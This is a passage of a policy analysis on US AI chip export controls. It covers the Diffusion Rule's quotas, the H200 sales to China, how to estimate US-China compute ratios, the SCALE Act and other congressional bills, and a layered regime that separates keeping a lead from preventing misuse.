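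Buyers in the middle tier could order up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence and without counting them towards the quota. This spared universities and ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, and 1,700 chips would not have helped a rival catch up with the frontier. But at 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many H100s could do the arithmetic needed to train DeepSeek-V3 in about two months. They could also run about 60 copies of Kimi K3. The exemption made sense for preserving a lead but not for denying a capability, because it would have let a well-funded criminal group buy far more chips than it needed.

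The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, but not weights that a developer had published. The licences could have made it harder for a rival to get an American company's best model, but the published models are the ones terrorists can most easily use. CSIS adds that the exemption gave developers in middle-tier countries a reason to publish, because that freed their models from American control. A measure meant to protect the lead might therefore have increased the number of capable models available to everyone.

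The quotas would have permitted the same amount of computing power each year. CSIS says they would have shrunk over time, but only the number of chips would have fallen, because newer chips are faster. A quota of 50,000 H100s equals about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, and chips in 2027 would be faster still. The quota would have shrunk each year relative to the growing clusters at the frontier, but grown about threefold each year relative to the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability.

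The quota was also generous by the government's own standard. CSIS says the rule was meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it defined as 10²⁶ FLOP. A country that put its whole quota into one cluster could have completed a training run of that size in about two months.

Countries in the middle tier had good reason to object. Poland and the Baltic states were placed there despite their strong support for American security policy. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, because developers there planned to increase its data-centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. CSIS also warned that some countries might develop their own AI technology to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing. A government can ask its allies to help stop terrorists, but persuading them that this requires staying a generation behind is harder.

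Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce them, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditor. The rule formally remained in place until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded it and confirmed that it had never been enforced.

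Morrison Foerster notes that the department removed the controls on model weights but kept one part of the rule that applies worldwide. American export rules can still apply to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever the chips are going. The rule's short history is evidence that restricting most of the world is politically difficult, but it doesn't show whether the quotas would have slowed China or anyone else.

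### Selling H200s to China

President Trump's policy on the H200 chip was a narrower compromise between restricting China and selling to it. In December 2025, he announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the policy as a move from strict exclusion to managed access.

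The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, limits shipments of each chip model to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must certify that its exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and Chinese buyers must screen the people who use their chips remotely. One stated aim is to keep the buyer's country from overtaking the United States in computing power. A ratio only slightly above 1 to 1 would satisfy that aim.

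The 50 per cent cap applies to each chip model separately and counts past American purchases, so it does not set a fixed ratio between the two countries. CNAS (2026) estimates that Nvidia has sold two million H200s, about 85 per cent of them to American customers, so China could buy up to 850,000. A similar AMD chip would bring the total to nearly 900,000. AI Frontiers says the rule could allow as many as two million, but the lower figure is easier to trust because CNAS shows how it reached it.

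Even the lower figure is large for China. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* calculates that 900,000 of these chips equal about two years of Chinese production, though the production estimates it cites give a range of one and a half to four years. American companies have mostly stopped buying H200s, so the cap should not grow much more.

It would grow quickly if the government extended the policy to newer chips. IAPS points out that no law prevents this. If China bought half as many of every new American chip as the United States did, the American advantage would eventually fall to 2 to 1, or less once China added its own chips.

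Beijing's import policy has held back sales more than the American cap has. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

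If Beijing let those chips in, China's compute would rise by about a fifth. By ChinaTalk's middle estimate of China's compute, the American advantage would fall from at most about sixfold to about fivefold. In a single cluster, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly fifty times the compute used to train GPT-4, in about seven weeks.

### How to estimate a compute ratio

Some critics want to limit China's total computing power instead of the number of each chip it buys. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed this in an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He suggested keeping China's total at no more than a tenth of America's, so the United States would sell chips only while its advantage was at least 10 to 1. AI Frontiers prefers a target of 8 or 9 to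 1, which would allow more sales.

To calculate the ratio, analysts multiply the number of working chips of each type by their speed and add up the results for each country. For China, they have to estimate how many chips its factories make, how many it imports legally, how many are smuggled in and how long they all last. These estimates can differ widely. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. If all the chips were Huawei's 910C, which is about three-quarters as fast as an H200, this disagreement over one company's output in one year would amount to roughly 450,000 H100s, or about a sixth of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country.

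A 10-to-1 rule could allow or forbid sales depending on who counts the chips. AI Frontiers puts the present ratio between 9 and 12 to 1. Epoch AI estimates about 7 to 1 by country, at which the rule would forbid all sales, and about 14 to 1 by owner, at which it would allow them. The proposal in Moolenaar's letter would count chips made in China and chips sold to it, but not the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

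Exports approved because of a mistaken estimate can also keep affecting the ratio after the estimate is corrected. Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of compute and China has 100, but analysts find only 80 of China's. They calculate a ratio of 12.5 to 1, and officials approve 20 units of exports to bring it down to 10 to 1. The true ratio is then 8.3 to 1. When analysts discover the other 20 units a year later, officials can stop further sales, but the exported chips may keep working for years. According to AI Frontiers, for example, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that China imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023.

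Rapid growth makes a single mistake easier to correct. If the American total tripled to 3,000 units, China's allowance would rise to 300, and officials could approve 20 fewer units than they otherwise would. But they could not take back the models China had trained in the meantime. Growth would not help if analysts missed the same share of China's chips every year, as they might with smuggled chips, because the error would grow with the total.

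Moolenaar has suggested that intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers objects that these agencies are not set up for such commercial work, and that one wrong estimate would determine a year of orders. More frequent estimates would reduce that second problem, but officials would still have to choose which kind of error to risk. A cautious rule would allow sales only if the whole plausible range was above 10 to 1. That rule would block all sales, because ChinaTalk's middle estimate of China's compute implies a ratio of at most about 6 to 1, and its highest estimate implies only about 3 to 1.

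### Matching China's own chips

Moolenaar's newer proposal, the SCALE Act, uses a quantity that is easier to observe. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards* explains that American companies could sell chips with up to 110 per cent of the performance of those China can already make at scale. The Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence would publish measurements of Chinese hardware, including processing power, memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips. They would update these figures regularly, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*.

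Under this test, if the best chip China makes at scale is the 910C, Nvidia could not sell China the H200, which has about 32 per cent more processing power. It could sell a chip slightly better than the 910C, and so compete with Huawei without giving China the benefit of every American improvement. Nobody can count every chip in China, but engineers can buy a chip and measure its speed.

The proposal's main weakness is that a limit on chip quality does not restrict quantity. A million chips at 110 per cent of the 910C's speed would add as much computing power as about 830,000 H100s. AI Frontiers therefore proposes combining a quality limit with a cap on the number of chips. It also recommends that officials consider only chips that China makes in commercial quantities, so that a company could not raise the limit by demonstrating one fast prototype. Officials and chip sellers would probably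 still argue about how much production counts as commercial.

Limits that match Chinese chips or keep a fixed ratio would not deny anyone a particular capability, because the limits would rise as technology advanced while the compute needed for an attack continued to fall.

### What Congress may change

In early December 2026, Congress was close to adding three chip bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support for the first time. His approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

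The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 policy could continue, but each licence might be contested politically.

The ban's time limit is better suited to preserving a lead than to denying an ability. At the growth rates in the first table, the largest training runs would become eight times bigger in 18 months, so a rival without new chips would fall well behind, but the compute needed to reach a given ability would also fall about fivefold. Unlike a permanent limit, a temporary ban would also give Congress an opportunity to decide whether the ban was still worthwhile.

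The other two bills are the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. Faisal reports that negotiators have softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing a complete ban on servicing them.

The bills could still change. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. Congress is also investigating the present policy. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

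### The case for one regime and the case for several

A single regime would avoid duplicated work. Measuring how much compute China has and finding an unregistered training run both require records of who owns large numbers of chips. The same smuggler might supply both a Chinese laboratory and a criminal group, so one team of investigators could pursue both cases. Governments also depend on the same few companies for both goals, and Nvidia or TSMC could comply more easily with one set of reporting rules than with three. Allies might be more willing to cooperate if the controls also protected them from terrorists.

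The first argument for separate instruments is that officials cannot raise and lower the same limit at once, and the limits needed for the two goals diverge by more than a factor of ten each year. A combined policy also makes failure hard to recognise. If China falls further behind while criminals gain a dangerous ability, supporters can point to China and say the policy is working. Officials might also relax a rule to increase sales without noticing that someone else was relying on it to prevent misuse.

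Separation could also make cooperation with China easier. A Chinese company might report a dangerous flaw in its model to a safety institute, but it would hesitate if the same institute decided how many chips it could buy. Even with separate bodies, the company would have to trust the institute not to share its information with the officials who set chip limits.

### A layered design

A government could use the same records and enforcement for both goals while setting separate limits for each. One register would show where large groups of chips are, and one agency would pursue people who break the rules.

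To preserve a lead over China, officials would limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy and rent. They would revise these limits as the frontier moved, and the limits would expire unless the government renewed them. To reduce the danger of losing control of AI, the government would require all developers of very large models, including the leading American companies, to report and test them. Against misuse, it would ask companies to test models before publishing their weights, require simple identity checks for chip rentals, and make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. It would not rely on a compute limit to prevent misuse.

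Suppose a Chinese company applies to buy 10,000 H200s. The chips would increase China's total compute by less than half of one per cent, so officials concerned only with the lead might approve the sale. But at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Officials concerned with misuse would ask how the company would test the resulting model and whether it planned to publish it. They might approve the sale on condition that an outside laboratory tested the model first. A rule based only on the compute ratio would not require anyone to ask about publication.

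The condition would be hard to enforce once the chips had arrived. The United States could refuse the company more chips, but it could not withdraw a published model. A company that trained on Huawei's chips would not need an American licence. The misuse rules would therefore depend on an agreement with China, and limits on chip sales might make that agreement harder to reach.

Separate rules can also become complicated. According to CSIS, American export controls had grown by several hundred pages in the 30 months to early 2025. Large companies can hire lawyers to help them comply, but a small cloud company might stop serving foreign customers. Someone would also have to settle disputes among officials who wanted to sell chips, those who wanted to slow China and those who worried about terrorists. In the United States that would often be the president, whose decision might depend on trade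 talks.

The Diffusion Rule had several layers, including quotas, an exemption for small orders and controls on weights, but it tied its main limits to the frontier or to countries' overall supply of chips. Nothing in it would have become stricter as a particular dangerous ability became cheaper. A better design would need at least one measure triggered by tests of what widely available models could do, even if that measure was repairing software or screening DNA orders instead of restricting more chips.

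Inspectors checking an agreement between the United States and China would need to know where each country's large clusters were, but listing those locations in the shared register would help either country plan to bomb the other's clusters. To reduce this risk, governments could share only regional totals and let inspectors choose a few sites to visit, though this would also make smuggled chips easier to hide.
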